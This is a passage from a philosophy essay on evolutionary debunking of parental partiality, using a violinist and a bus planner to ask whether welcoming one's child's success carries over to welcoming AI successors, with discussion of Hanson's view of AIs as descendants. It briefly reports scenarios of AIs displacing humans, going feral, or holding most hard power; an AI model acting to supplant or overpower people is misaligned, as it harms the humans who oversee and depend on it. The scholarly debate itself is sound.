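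Constructivism is one antirealist view that Street describes. On this view, a judgement about what someone has reason to do is true if she would still hold it after testing all her value judgements against one another. Some of the judgements she starts with come from evolution, but that does not count against them. If the violinist still believes after this test that her son's success is worth welcoming, she is right. A realist who has reflected just as carefully must still worry that she would believe this even if it were false.

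Antirealists can still be wrong by their own standards. The violinist might find on reflection that her gladness conflicts with something she values more, or that she does not want kin selection to determine what she welcomes. Sinclair adds that moral judgements can be justified, and are therefore open to debunking, even on some views that deny they represent facts. Constructivism protects premise 1 only where parents' values are sufficiently alike. If a father would go on resenting his daughter's success however long he reflected, a constructivist can't tell him that he has missed some fact about its value.

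Philosophers still disagree about realism. In *Good as Usual* (2025), Williamson defends the view that we know many mind-independent truths about what we ought to do, and he replies to some of Street's criticisms. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, objects that even if we have such knowledge, it doesn't settle what to do. On that view, the violinist might learn that she ought to welcome her son's success and still have to decide whether to welcome it.

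### How much confidence the argument removes

Suppose that, leaving aside how it strikes her, a woman thinks there is a 40% chance that parents are right to welcome being surpassed. She then takes into account that it seems obviously right to her. If she is four times likelier to have this intuition when the claim is true than when it is false, then

new odds = old odds × 4 = (0.4 / 0.6) × 4 = 8/3

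Odds of 8 to 3 are a probability of 8/11, or about 73%. If a debunker convinces her that she would have been just as likely to have the intuition if the claim were false, she should multiply her prior odds by 1 instead of 4, which leaves her at 40%.

She has lost a piece of evidence for the claim without gaining any against it. If she had started at 60% instead of 40%, the intuition would have raised her confidence to about 86% and debunking would have returned it to 60%, so she should still think the claim more likely true than false. To lower her confidence below its starting point, the debunker would have to show that the intuition is more likely if the claim is false than if it is true. If it were twice as likely, her confidence would fall from 40% to 25%.

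A process that has nothing to do with the truth doesn't make the beliefs it produces likely to be false. Street nevertheless concludes that most of our value judgements would probably be false if realism were true, partly because there are so many possible sets of values and so few could be right. This reasoning in effect gives each set a very low starting probability. Vavova objects that the same reasoning would cast doubt on all our beliefs, whether or not we had evolved.

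The woman may also be unsure whether the debunking argument succeeds. If she thinks there is an even chance that it completely discredits her intuition or does not weaken it at all, her confidence should be midway between 40% and 73%, or about 56%. This assumes that whether the argument succeeds has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Because the causal premise is so uncertain for parents, a partial loss of confidence like this is more realistic than a return to 40%.

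The effect of debunking also depends on which judgement the parent is making. Debunking could remove most of the support her intuition gives to the claim that her child's flourishing is good, but she probably has other grounds for it, since most people would say the same of any child. Her gladness gave little or no support to the claim that the more able should take over, so discrediting her gladness barely weakens that claim.

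## Whether debunking can remove parental partiality and nothing else

The violinist thinks her son's success is good, and she gives it more weight than she would a stranger's. This extra weight is partiality, which debunkers usually want to discredit. Few debunkers want to give up the belief that a young man's flourishing is good, or that suffering is bad. Without some such beliefs, they could not say that parents ought to feel differently.

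Philosophers often aim debunking arguments at single moral beliefs. *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2020) gives the belief that incest is always wrong as one example, and points out that if such narrow arguments never work, philosophers should stop making them. Joyce's imaginary pill, which implants a single belief, suggests how one could work. But natural selection probably shaped a great many beliefs, so debunking partiality by appeal to selection may also discredit beliefs that the debunker hoped to keep.

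### Darwin's bees

Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man and Selection in Relation to Sex* (1871) that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Cofnas (2020) quotes the passage in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*. A fertile daughter in a hive is a possible queen, so these mothers would be killing the children who could take their place. If another way of life could have made such killing seem right, perhaps the violinist's delight seems right to her only because she is human.

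Darwin quoted the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's response to the bee example in the second edition of 1874. According to Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Sidgwick answered that even if the example casts doubt on the particular rules of common-sense morality, it does not undermine the abstract utilitarian principle that we should produce as much well-being as possible. A thoughtful bee could presumably arrive at that principle too, and might then wonder whether killing daughters was best for everyone. On this view, the example casts doubt on rules such as a mother's special duty to her own children, but not on equal concern for everybody.

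Cofnas doubts that different selection pressures would have given us correspondingly different moral beliefs. There is some evidence that male chimpanzees routinely kill infants to make the mothers sexually receptive. Humans could have inherited a similar impulse, yet no human society tolerates such killing, and mothers, fathers and children all have reasons to forbid it. People with bees' instinct to kill their daughters might likewise have made laws against it. People also condemn extreme nepotism, even though it could help spread the nepotist's genes. If moral rules so often restrain evolved impulses, the impulse to favour one's children can't fully explain the belief that parents may favour them.

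### A principle that selection seems not to explain

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick found two principles self-evident. The first, rational egoism, is that each of us has reason to do what is best for ourselves. The second, universal benevolence, is that one individual's good matters no more than any other's. The two often conflict, and he ended the book seeing no way to choose between them.

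*The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2012) offers evolution as a way to choose between partiality and universal benevolence. Selection readily explains why people favour themselves and their relatives. It does not seem to explain belief in universal benevolence, because people who acted on that belief would have given strangers time and food that their own children needed.

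De Lazari-Radek and Singer attribute the belief to reason. Our ancestors became able to reason because this solved practical problems, but once they could reason, they could also discover truths that did nothing for their survival. People acquired higher mathematics in much the same way. Cofnas quotes the conditions under which de Lazari-Radek and Singer would call an intuition reliable to the highest degree:

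- Careful reflection leaves people convinced that it is self-evident.
- Other careful thinkers independently agree.
- No plausible explanation traces it to evolution or to any other process that does not track the truth.

They think universal benevolence meets all these conditions. As evidence of agreement, they cite versions of the Golden Rule (treat others as you would like them to treat you) from Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Hindu and Buddhist writings. In their view, egoism fails the last condition, and the belief that we owe more to our own children seems to fail it too. They repeat Sidgwick's claim that this belief is "certainly not" self-evident when the happiness of other children depends just as much on what we do. They allow that parents may have such a duty, but say its justification cannot start from how strongly we feel it.

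Parental partiality is an easier target for this argument than egoism. Crisp points out that selection should favour people who care about their kin as well as themselves, whereas a pure egoist cares about nobody else.

### Kahane's dilemma

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, grants for the sake of argument that selection explains partiality and does not explain universal benevolence. He argues that utilitarians still cannot use this result, for roughly the following reasons:

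(1) Universal benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally, but it leaves open what is good for anyone.

(2) Selection explains our core beliefs about what is good for people, above all the belief that pain is bad, at least as well as it explains partiality.

(3) So if an off-track origin removes the support for partiality, it also removes the support for the belief that pain is bad.

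(4) If some defence saves the belief about pain despite its origin, the same defence saves partiality.

(5) So debunking cannot remove partiality and leave us with the belief that suffering is bad.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer concede the first step, and say that without a theory of well-being their principle is "empty of content". Without one, a mother who wanted to treat her son and a stranger's son equally would not know what to give either of them. For the second step, Kahane borrows Street's example of an imaginary animal that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking and so would have left few descendants. This explanation of why animals dislike such feelings requires much less speculation than any account of how people came to believe in duties to their families.

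Another of Kahane's reasons for the second step applies especially well to parents. A tendency to put one's own children first would not have helped them unless the parent also believed that hunger, injury and death were bad for them. If selection produced partiality, it must also have produced some beliefs about well-being. A debunker who attributes the violinist's partiality to kin selection can therefore hardly deny that selection also influenced her idea of what is good for her son.

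De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that if every theory of well-being has an evolutionary explanation, none has an advantage over the rest, and we can go back to our other reasons for choosing among them. Kahane compares this to a dispute among cult members about what makes their leader great. If they discover that they believe in his greatness only because they were brainwashed, they should conclude that they have no reason to think him great, rather than resume the dispute.

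Some ideas about the good life might survive debunking, because selection would never have favoured them. Kahane mentions the ascetic contemplation of philosophical truths and celibate communion with God. A utilitarian left with only these ideas would have to want everyone's children to live in one of these ways, and could not object to pain. Singer has argued for decades that we should relieve suffering, so he would presumably not accept this conclusion.

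### Can pain be an exception?

The most direct way out of the dilemma is to deny that selection explains why we think pain is bad. Kahane considers this hopeless, but Bramble defends it in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain* (2017). An animal that already hates pain has a strong motive to avoid it, so also believing that pain is bad would add little to its chances of survival. A debunker can answer that selection produced the hatred and that the belief is a by-product of it.

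Bramble suggests that our distant ancestors may have hated pain before injuries caused them any. Random mutations then made injury painful for some, who took more care and left more young. In that case, selection favored painful injuries because the animals already hated pain, and they may have hated it because it really is bad.

The obvious alternative is that our hatred of pain and the painfulness of injury evolved together as an efficient alarm. Bramble replies that any feeling could then have served as the alarm, whereas pain seems by its nature to deserve our hatred. But an evolved alarm would probably also seem to deserve it. Kahane also distinguishes knowing by introspection what pain is like from knowing that it is objectively bad. And it is unclear what would have caused pain in animals whose injuries did not hurt, or why they would have kept a hatred that was no use to them.

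If Bramble is right, however, the debunker gets the asymmetry she wants. Pain would be bad whoever felt it, and Bramble gives no similar reason to think that one's own child's pain matters more. The debunker would then have grounds to say that the violinist's son benefits from his success to the extent that he enjoys it, but she would need a further argument to say that playing well is good for him in itself.

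### Reason, conviction and antirealism

The debunker could also say that selection led us to believe that pain is bad and that reason independently confirms it. Kahane objects that many people would say the same about partiality. If the debunker answers that partiality only seems reasonable because we evolved to think so, a sceptic can make the same claim about the badness of pain. The debunker might instead show by argument alone that partiality does not survive reflection, but then she would not need the appeal to evolution.

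The debunker could also assume that pain is bad and use that to explain why selection led us to the truth, as in the third-factor replies to Street. Kahane does not decide whether this is legitimate. If it is, a parent may equally assume that she owes more to her own child and explain how selection led her to see this. The two assumptions are not quite equal, since almost nobody denies that pain is bad, while some philosophers deny that we owe more to our own children. But a debunker who relies on this difference is appealing to how widely people share a conviction, and most people seem to share the one about children.

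Antirealism more easily protects the belief that pain is bad. If value depends on our attitudes, it doesn't matter that selection shaped them. But the same reasoning protects partiality, and it may undermine universal benevolence, because most people's attitudes are partial. Kahane suspects that many people would rather give up universal benevolence than the belief that pain is bad, and he wonders whether de Lazari-Radek and Singer would too.

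A mixed view might do better, on which what is good for a person depends on what that person wants, but the requirement to treat everyone's good equally is true whatever anyone wants. The violinist's son wants to play in a national orchestra, so his success is good for him, and it matters no more than a stranger's. This would remove partiality and keep most of our beliefs about well-being. But a defender of partiality can also hold a mixed view, on which a mother's special reasons depend on her love for her son. The debunker then has to explain why attitudes can settle what is good for the son but not what his mother has reason to do.

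### A weaker rule

Kahane's dilemma depends on a strict rule that an intuition with an off-track origin loses all its force unless something else supports it. *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules* (Hooker, 2016) describes a milder rule, which de Lazari-Radek and Singer proposed in a 2014 book. Under this rule, when two widely shared intuitions conflict and only one has an off-track explanation, we have good reason to prefer the other.

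This rule might let the debunker reject parental partiality and still believe that pain is bad. Hardly anyone has an intuition that conflicts with the belief that pain is bad, so the rule allows her to keep it. Partiality conflicts with universal benevolence, so she would have to give it up. But the rule assumes that an intuition with an off-track origin can keep some force, and the example of the cult counts against that assumption. The rule also favours universal benevolence only if people widely share that intuition and it has no off-track explanation of its own.

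Mogensen and MacAskill (2022), in *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty*, also reject all-or-nothing debunking. They argue that a debunking argument should lower our confidence in a belief, but never to zero. Their example is a choice between electrocuting one person and letting two others be electrocuted, but the reasoning also applies to parents.

Suppose a mother can recommend either her daughter or a stranger for a post, and the stranger would gain more from it. Let p be her confidence in impartiality, 1 − p her confidence that she should favour her daughter, and w her confidence that the post would be good for whoever gets it. If each view counts the wrong choice as 20 units worse than the right one, the expected advantage of recommending the stranger is

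w × [20p − 20(1 − p)] = 20w(2p − 1)

In Mogensen and MacAskill's figures, p starts at 30% and w at 99%. The advantage is −7.92, so the mother should recommend her daughter. If a debunking argument against partiality raises p to 70%, the advantage becomes 7.92. Suppose another argument, against her beliefs about well-being, then lowers w to 30%. The advantage shrinks to 2.4, but she should still recommend the stranger. As long as w is above zero, whom she should recommend depends only on whether p is more than half.

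The answer can change if the mother has a reason to favour her daughter that does not depend on the post being good for the daughter, such as a promise to recommend her. As w falls, the promise counts for more relative to the benefits and may decide what the mother should do. Mogensen and MacAskill make the same point about rights, which may make it wrong to electrocute people without their consent even if it does them no harm.

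This seems to be the best answer to Kahane, because it explains how a person can doubt her beliefs about well-being and still have reason to become more impartial. But it works only if debunking weakens partiality more than it weakens universal benevolence. Mogensen and MacAskill think it would, even if universal benevolence is only a reasoned extension of evolved concern for family and neighbours, because partial theories stay closer to that evolved concern. Others doubt that partiality is more vulnerable to debunking.

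### Whether partiality is self-evident

Crisp thinks kin altruism can claim to be self-evident too. He calls Sidgwick's denial that we owe more to our own children "somewhat remarkable" and strongly suspects that the vast majority of rational people would reject such extreme impartiality. De Lazari-Radek and Singer say that strong feeling is not enough to justify a duty to one's own children. Crisp agrees, but adds that strong feeling is not enough to justify universal benevolence either. He also notes that the religious traditions de Lazari-Radek and Singer cite generally base duties on roles or reciprocity and are far from impersonal.

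Crisp, however, has moved towards them on egoism. He once defended something like Sidgwick's view that egoism and utilitarianism are both rational. He now imagines two planets, one where people are willing to sacrifice value for no reason and another where people put no weight on whether a benefit goes to themselves or to somebody else. He finds the rationality of the people who waste value more doubtful. A preference for oneself depends on identity, which he thinks is a less secure basis for judgement than value.

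A mother's partiality also depends on identity, since what matters to her is that this young man is her son. Crisp also doubts that people have selves that last over time, and the violinist presumably values her son partly as the same person she began teaching when he was five. Crisp's reasons for distrusting egoism may therefore extend to parental partiality, though he does not say so. But the utilitarian principle he calls undeniable is only that, other things being equal, we have a reason to produce more happiness. He says that other reasons could outweigh it, including partiality to relatives and friends. Someone could accept that principle and still think the violinist is right to care more about her son.

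Hooker questions whether selection explains ordinary partiality well. In his example, Jack is too old to have more children and can help his very elderly mother, his 33-year-old daughter or himself. If his mother would gain much more than the others, and Jack has no promises or quarrels to consider, common-sense morality requires him to help her. Selection would favour helping his daughter, who can still have children. So our intuitions about family duties do not simply favour whatever would spread our genes.

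The case is less damaging to a debunker than it looks. Selection could have produced a general love for close family, which might then lead people to help an elderly mother. The case also concerns a duty to a parent, whereas common sense and selection usually favor the same response when a child does well. But Jack's duty suggests that common-sense partiality includes some concern for who would benefit most, which kin selection alone would not lead us to expect.

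Cofnas raises a further difficulty. Kin selection would dispose the violinist to favour her own son, but it is not obvious how this would lead her to think that every mother should favour hers, including the mother of the candidate her son beat. Under this general principle, she should approve of other people's partiality even when it works against her family. A debunker can probably explain why the principle seems natural to her, but only by appealing to culture or reasoning as well as selection.

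### Debunking universal benevolence

Cofnas offers an off-track explanation of universal benevolence. He does not claim to know that it is correct, and calls it a how-possibly explanation, meaning one that shows how known causes could have produced something, given plausible guesses about the circumstances. He thinks evolutionary explanations of partiality are no better. If such explanations are enough to undermine a belief, they threaten universal benevolence as well as partiality; otherwise, partiality survives.

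Cofnas's explanation begins with empathy, which probably evolved because it led people to help relatives and people they cooperated with. People also distinguish less sharply between insiders and outsiders when they feel safe and prosperous. Late eighteenth-century Britain was both by earlier standards, and growing trade gave people selfish reasons to value peaceful relations with foreigners. Philosophers who felt some concern for foreigners and animals then looked for a consistent principle. Jeremy Bentham found one in the capacity to suffer, and in 1780 he formulated what Cofnas regards as the first explicit version of universal benevolence.

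Consistency alone does not connect such reasoning to moral truth. Cofnas borrows an example from Kahane of a man who feels compelled to count every blade of grass in his backyard. Someone might tell him that his backyard is nothing special, and that he ought to count all the grass on earth. If the original compulsion had nothing to do with moral truth, neither does the extended one. Likewise, if a mother's concern for her own child has no connection with moral truth, extending it to every child does not create one.

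Cofnas also disputes the claim that careful thinkers in many traditions agree on universal benevolence. The Golden Rule does not require anyone to maximise the good of all, and it leaves out animals. Most rabbinic commentators take "neighbour" in Leviticus's command to love your neighbour to mean a fellow Jew. The Confucians rejected impartial concern outright, and Mencius called the philosopher Mozi a beast for teaching it.

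Mozi supports de Lazari-Radek and Singer's case better than the Golden Rule does, because he taught equal concern for all people in China more than two thousand years before Bentham. He lived in a time of war as well as growing trade, so British prosperity can't have been necessary for the idea. But he argued from the impartiality of Heaven, which he saw as something like a personal god, and Cofnas counts this as another off-track route if the religious premises are false. Hooker likewise suggests that utilitarian intuitions could have spread through belief in a perfectly impartial and benevolent god.

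The historical details are open to question, and many people in prosperous societies have never become utilitarians. But de Lazari-Radek and Singer's third condition requires that there be no plausible off-track explanation, so Cofnas only has to show that there is one, and he probably has. He also concludes that such explanations leave no reason to believe in moral facts beyond the natural world. A debunker who wants to tell parents what they objectively ought to feel cannot accept that conclusion.

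Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, also argues that debunking undermines both egoism and utilitarianism or neither. He thinks benevolence is open to debunking too, but his main objection is that debunking is irrelevant on the view of reason that de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept. They follow Sidgwick in holding that a belief can have a cause and still be rational. Crisp, defending egoism, makes the related point that arithmetic's usefulness for survival does not undermine our justification for believing that 7 + 5 = 12. If we can simply see that universal benevolence is true, it does not matter how we came to believe it, and a parent who thinks she can see that she owes more to her child may say the same about her own belief.

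### What the parent may keep

Suppose the debunker undermines partiality but leaves universal benevolence intact. The violinist should then welcome being surpassed by an abler stranger as readily as by her son, provided that everyone concerned would benefit equally either way. She need not be less delighted when her son wins his place, since she could instead take more delight in the success of strangers. If the stranger's success would do more good, perhaps because he has fewer other chances, she should welcome it more than her son's.

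She might still have good reason to treat her son differently in daily life. As Hooker explains, utilitarians think people usually do more good by following familiar moral rules than by calculating the effects of each act. A utilitarian can therefore encourage parents to look after their own children, who generally do better when particular adults are responsible for them. But this justifies partiality only as a means to everyone's good, and would not make the violinist right to think her son's success matters more than a stranger's.

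If parental partiality survives debunking, a mother's gladness that her son has surpassed her may have a justification that concerns only him. She can say that he is her son and that she has taught him since he was five. Other parents can say similar things about their own children, but that gives her no special reason to be glad when those children overtake her. The more her gladness depends on this relationship, the less it shows about how people should feel when an AI or someone other than their child surpasses them.

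Debunking could also undermine both, as it would under the strict rule if Cofnas is right about benevolence. The parent would then lack support for her gladness, but a critic would have no better support for telling her to be impartial.

Debunking seems unlikely to remove only partiality, because the debunker needs a rule strict enough to defeat partiality but lenient enough to spare both universal benevolence and the badness of pain. The milder rules come closest, and could give a parent some reason to trust her partiality less when it conflicts with a larger benefit to someone else. That reason would matter if the violinist had sat on the jury that chose between her son and a better player, but it would matter much less to her gladness at being surpassed, which takes nothing from anyone.

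## What the verdict on parents implies for AI successors

The violinist may be right to be glad that her son has surpassed her. Whether that bears on AI depends on why she is right, because some good reasons for her gladness apply only to her son.

### Four explanations of parents' gladness

Perhaps parents have noticed something general, such as that it is good when anyone's life goes well, or that nobody has a claim to remain superior. Of the explanations considered here, only this one carries over directly to AI. But a machine's life can go well only if the machine is conscious or has interests of some other kind. The principle that nobody has a claim to remain superior applies whatever the machine is like inside, but it only gives us a reason not to complain about being surpassed, not a reason to be glad.

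Parents may instead have a reason that applies only to their own child. If the violinist is right to be glad that her son surpasses her because he is her biological child, no AI can give her the same reason. If she is right because she taught him for seventeen years, the engineers who trained an AI might have a similar reason. But most people had no more part in training the AI than her neighbours had in raising her son. Developers do train AI on ordinary people's writing, but that doesn't make those people like parents, just as a woman whose letter to a newspaper helped a boy learn to read is not his mother. On this explanation, parents are right to be glad, but the analogy fails because most people don't have a parent's relationship to AI.

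If the gladness is only a bias left by kin selection, it is no evidence about AI either way, and we shouldn't trust the feeling if a machine provokes it. Parental love seems to respond to familiar signs of kinship, and engineers can build those signs into machines. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) describes Schwitzgebel's visit to ASIMO, a four-foot robot with big dark eyes, at Disneyland. He expected little, but by the end he would have been very reluctant to shoot it, though he might have enjoyed shooting his laptop. He and Garza assume that ASIMO is no more conscious than the laptop, and they recommend designing AIs so that people's feelings about them match their moral status. MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015) suggests that if robots are to have special status as our children, we should give them expressive faces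 and only four limbs.

Parents may also be glad because they take some of the credit or expect help in old age. The people who build an AI can take credit for it, and its shareholders can expect dividends. Whether everyone else has a similar reason to be glad depends on what they get from the AI. Robin Hanson, the economist who counts AIs as literal descendants, offers some hope in a podcast interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*. He asks why we don't kill retired people and take their property, since most of us don't care about most of them. He answers that we share laws and financial institutions with them, and anyone who helped rob one group would have to wonder who was next. AIs that lived under the same institutions might leave people's property alone for the same reason.

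In his essay series on otherness and control, Joe Carlsmith says he thinks Hanson assumes too readily that such incentives would still protect humans once AIs had most of the hard power. Even if Hanson is right, his argument gives people a reason to own property, since those who own none have little to look forward to.

### One job, three successors

Suppose Ruth plans the bus timetables for a small city. At 58 she loses the job to a successor who does it better. Passengers wait a little less, the city pays the same, and Ruth gets the same settlement whoever takes over. The successor might be her daughter, a stranger, or an AI system whose owner charges only what it costs to run.

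Let B be the benefit to passengers, s what the job adds to the successor's life, and L what Ruth loses. Let k be the weight that Ruth may give her daughter's good, where a stranger's counts as 1. Let q be the chance that the AI has a life that can go well, and assume that if it does, the job is worth as much to the AI as to a person. Ruth's reason to welcome each successor is then

Daughter: B + ks − L

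Stranger: B + s − L

AI: B + qs − L

The table uses invented figures, with B at 20, s at 5, q at 0.1 and L at 22.

| Successor | Ruth may favour her daughter (k = 3) | Ruth may not (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter | 13 | 3 |
| Stranger | 3 | 3 |
| AI | −1.5 | −1.5 |

In the first column, Ruth should welcome her daughter and regret the AI, even though the passengers benefit equally from both. These attitudes would be consistent, and welcoming her daughter would give her no reason to view the AI more warmly.

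Debunking Ruth's partiality would lower her daughter's figure to the stranger's but leave the AI's unchanged. So the dispute about whether parents may favour their own children has no bearing on how Ruth should feel about the AI, though it matters a good deal to what her gladness shows.

Different figures would change the answers. If L were 15, Ruth should welcome all three. If the AI only planned better timetables in another city and Ruth kept her job, L would be zero and she would have every reason to be pleased. And if she expects her daughter to support her, she loses less when her daughter takes over, which again has nothing to do with the AI.

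Nobody knows what q is. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, Schwitzgebel (2023) says we might soon build AIs whose personhood is debatable. If we treat them as persons, we may sacrifice real human interests for something that has no interests worth the sacrifice, but if we don't, we may seriously wrong them. Ruth faces a small version of this dilemma.

The case also leaves out scale. Ruth's daughter will eventually retire and somebody else will plan the buses, but the AI need not retire, and copies of it could be planning buses everywhere. Even if Ruth is right to welcome it in her own city, humanity could be wrong to welcome the same change in every job at once.

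### Hanson's argument from descent

Hanson has an argument for AI successors that does not require parents to be right about anything. He wrote in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that future AIs are "literally our descendants", and he defends the word in a blog post, *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. Put together with the interview, the argument runs:

(1) In the general theory of Darwinian selection, a thing's descendants are later things that resemble it because it caused them to.

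(2) Humans pass on their features mainly through culture, and AIs are taking in nearly all the human culture that they can.

(3) So AIs are descendants of humans.

(4) Selection favours creatures that indulge their descendants, even very different ones, and that are wary of existing rivals, even similar ones.

(5) AIs capable of being our rivals do not exist yet, and if they ever do, it will be because we made them.

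(6) So selection favours indulging them.

Hanson points out that Darwin knew nothing about DNA and supposed only that creatures somehow pass on features to their offspring. Like Moravec, Hanson counts culture as a second kind of heredity. He thinks it has mattered more than DNA in human evolution for at least ten thousand years, and in the interview he suggests a million. Through culture, AIs inherit laughter, friendship, music, markets and law, and they will pass these on to the AIs they help build.

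This argument is harder to debunk than the appeal to parents. Hanson can agree with the debunker that selection would have made parents indulgent whatever the moral facts were, because that is close to his fourth premise. His wide definition of descendants also fits some of the evidence that is hard to explain by kin selection. Pupils and adopted children inherit a great deal from the people who teach and raise them, so by that definition a teacher who is glad when a pupil surpasses her is also indulging a descendant.

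### Whether an AI is a descendant

Hanson accepts some odd consequences of his definition. If you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles the same way, those pebbles are your descendants. So are the novels your novel inspires and the copies of a computer virus you write. He says most such descendants are not worth much, because they share few features with you or the line soon dies out.

That position is consistent, but it means that being a descendant is not in itself a reason for indulgence. The reason must come from Hanson's other criteria. He thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most from us, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants, and are most likely to spread in a wide range of circumstances. He expects advanced AIs to meet these criteria well, mostly because they inherit so much from us. But AIs that displaced our grandchildren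 would be harming our other descendants, so his case also depends on his claim that AIs would respect people's property and lives.

Tim Tyler, who blogs about cultural evolution, objects to Hanson's definition of descendants in *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024). He says that Hanson confuses genes with memes, the units of culture that people copy from one another. A human being carries many separate lines of inheritance, each with its own generations, so we have to ask which line an AI descends from. AIs will inherit our memes but not our DNA, and if they replace us, our genetic line ends. Tyler therefore thinks that people who protest are objecting to competition from another lineage, not making the "huge evolutionary mistake" that Hanson accuses them of. He adds that Hanson's definition would also count the gut bacteria we excrete as our descendants, though selection has hardly made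 us inclined to indulge them.

Hamilton's rule, rb > c, makes the objection more exact. An AI carries none of a person's DNA, so r is zero, and selection on genes does not favour giving up anything for it, however much it gains. In a similar rule for culture, r would measure how many of a person's habits and ideas the AI has taken over, and that rule might favour a large sacrifice. But b and c would count copied ideas in the cultural rule and children in the genetic one, and biology provides no way to convert between them. Hanson's conclusion that selection favours indulging AIs is therefore true at most of a person's cultural lineage.

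Tyler thinks that spreading ideas already conflicts with having children. People who spend time and money on learning and spreading ideas have less left for babies, and he blames this for the fall in birth rates. He quotes Hanson as calling fertility the clearest proof that culture can drift in a biologically maladaptive direction. Tyler doesn't think it is drift, because he thinks memes are outcompeting genes. But the objection relies only on a premise they both accept, that what spreads a culture can be bad for the genes of the people in it.

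An AI might also not be a descendant at all. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* classes AI as a tool, and tools as part of what Richard Dawkins called the extended phenotype, the effects a creature's genes have outside its body. A beaver's dam has no offspring and no evolutionary fitness of its own. Selection favours beavers that build dams useful to beavers, and by the same reasoning it would favour people who build AIs useful to people.

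*The Selfish Machine* compares AIs to domesticated animals, whose breeding people plan. It argues that market competition among AIs is unlikely to favour selfish ones while humans are doing the planning. But it also says that AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they went feral and reproduced without supervision. Feral AIs would be a lineage in the full sense that Hanson wants, but they would also be the most dangerous to us.

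Hanson draws too sharp a contrast between descendants and rivals. The farmer's daughter is his descendant, but selection still favours a father who keeps the farm from her if he would lose too much by giving it up.

Hanson's own analogy raises a similar difficulty. He imagines someone who wants to stop people from leaving Earth, fearing that settlers in space would eventually outnumber those who stayed and might kill them. Hanson thinks this is a mistake, because there are no space people yet and both groups would be our descendants. He allows that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their personal descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. But nearly everybody is in that position with AI, since people who have children, or hope to, can expect their grandchildren to be worse suited than AIs to a world that AIs run.

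### From what selection favours to what we should do

Even if Hanson is right that selection favours people who indulge AIs, a person can know this and still ask whether to care. He writes that natural selection "does not approve" of favouring our own generation over later ones, but selection only means that creatures with some habits leave more descendants than creatures with others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls attempts to get moral guidance from evolution "prescriptive evolutionary ethics". The usual trouble with such attempts is that selection has also favoured much that we think is wrong, such as treating outsiders badly.

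Hendrycks (2023) starts from a view of the facts similar to Hanson's but recommends the opposite. He argues that selection may favour AIs that pursue their own interests with little regard for humans. Because this could be catastrophic, he wants people to counter it by designing AIs' motivations carefully, constraining what AIs can do, and building institutions that encourage cooperation. He and Hanson could agree completely about what selection favours and still disagree about what to do.

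Hanson might say that his advice is only for people who want descendants. His post *On Evolved Values* describes evolved creatures as acting roughly as if they valued having many descendants, at least in the environments where selection shaped them. If we want that too, perhaps we should want AIs. But people who use contraception evidently want other things more, and those who want descendants mostly want children. Even if biologists could define "descendants" more widely, a woman who longs for grandchildren has not misunderstood her own wish.

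Hanson also says in the interview that he would like humanity to grow in capacity, wisdom and extent, as long as it is full of creatures who are about as content as most humans have been, or who find their lives about as meaningful. This is a moral view that does not depend on selection. It is close to the general value that parents may have noticed, that it is good when anyone's life goes well. It would support welcoming AIs, whether or not they were our descendants, if their lives went well and they did not make ours worse.

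That leaves the question of how different successors may be. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson argues that our human descendants won't share our values either. Human cultures are malleable and have changed at roughly the pace of technology, which he expects to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He asks, in effect, whether it matters so much that these successors are metal if we would put up with strange humans. He adds in the interview that our ancestors might not have accepted us, since we have abandoned their gods and many of their traditions, yet we readily accept them. He thinks AIs will likewise see themselves as our continuation.

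Carlsmith replies that this is a poor test. Nearly everyone is glad that the process that produced them did not produce somebody else. If we carelessly created beings whose only aim was to maximise suffering, they would be glad too. A better question is whether our ancestors would approve of us if they understood us fully. Perhaps Aristotle, after hearing the arguments against slavery, would be glad that he had not been able to preserve it. But Hanson holds that values change mostly through competition and accident rather than reasoning, so on his view the ancient Greeks might be horrified by us however long they thought about it. Carlsmith asks why, in that case, we should let the same thing happen to us.

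He does not think this refutes Hanson, because he feels some discomfort himself at the idea of controlling what later people will value. That discomfort is reasonable, and it is a reason to leave our successors room to disagree with us, but it is far from a reason to be pleased with whatever they turn out to be.

### Which evolved feelings to trust

Hanson wants us to follow our evolved indulgence toward our descendants and overrule the evolved fears that he thinks AI arouses. He also has to overrule our preference for genetic relatives, which is at least as clearly a product of natural selection. This puts him in much the same position as debunkers who want to discredit parental partiality and keep everything else.

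The preference for genetic kin and the indulgence of children have the same history. Tyler notes that people once lived in small groups and got many of their memes from their families. A mother who indulged her child was therefore helping both her genes and her culture, and selection had little occasion to shape a choice between a child with her genes and a machine with her ideas. If the preference for kin is out of date because culture now carries most of what we pass on, then so is the indulgence. A reed warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick is also being indulgent, and biologists regard its indulgence as a mistake.

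Alternatively, Hanson could set all the instincts aside and appeal only to the theory, under which what matters is which lineages last. But selection favours whatever lasts. If the countries that restrict AI flourish and the others decline, selection will have favoured restriction, so the theory gives nobody a reason to give way beforehand.

On a more modest reading, Hanson may only be telling people who already trust their instincts about AI that those instincts are misfiring. That argument does not require evolution to have moral authority. If it works, it removes a reason to resist AI successors without giving a reason to welcome them.

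### What makers owe to what they make

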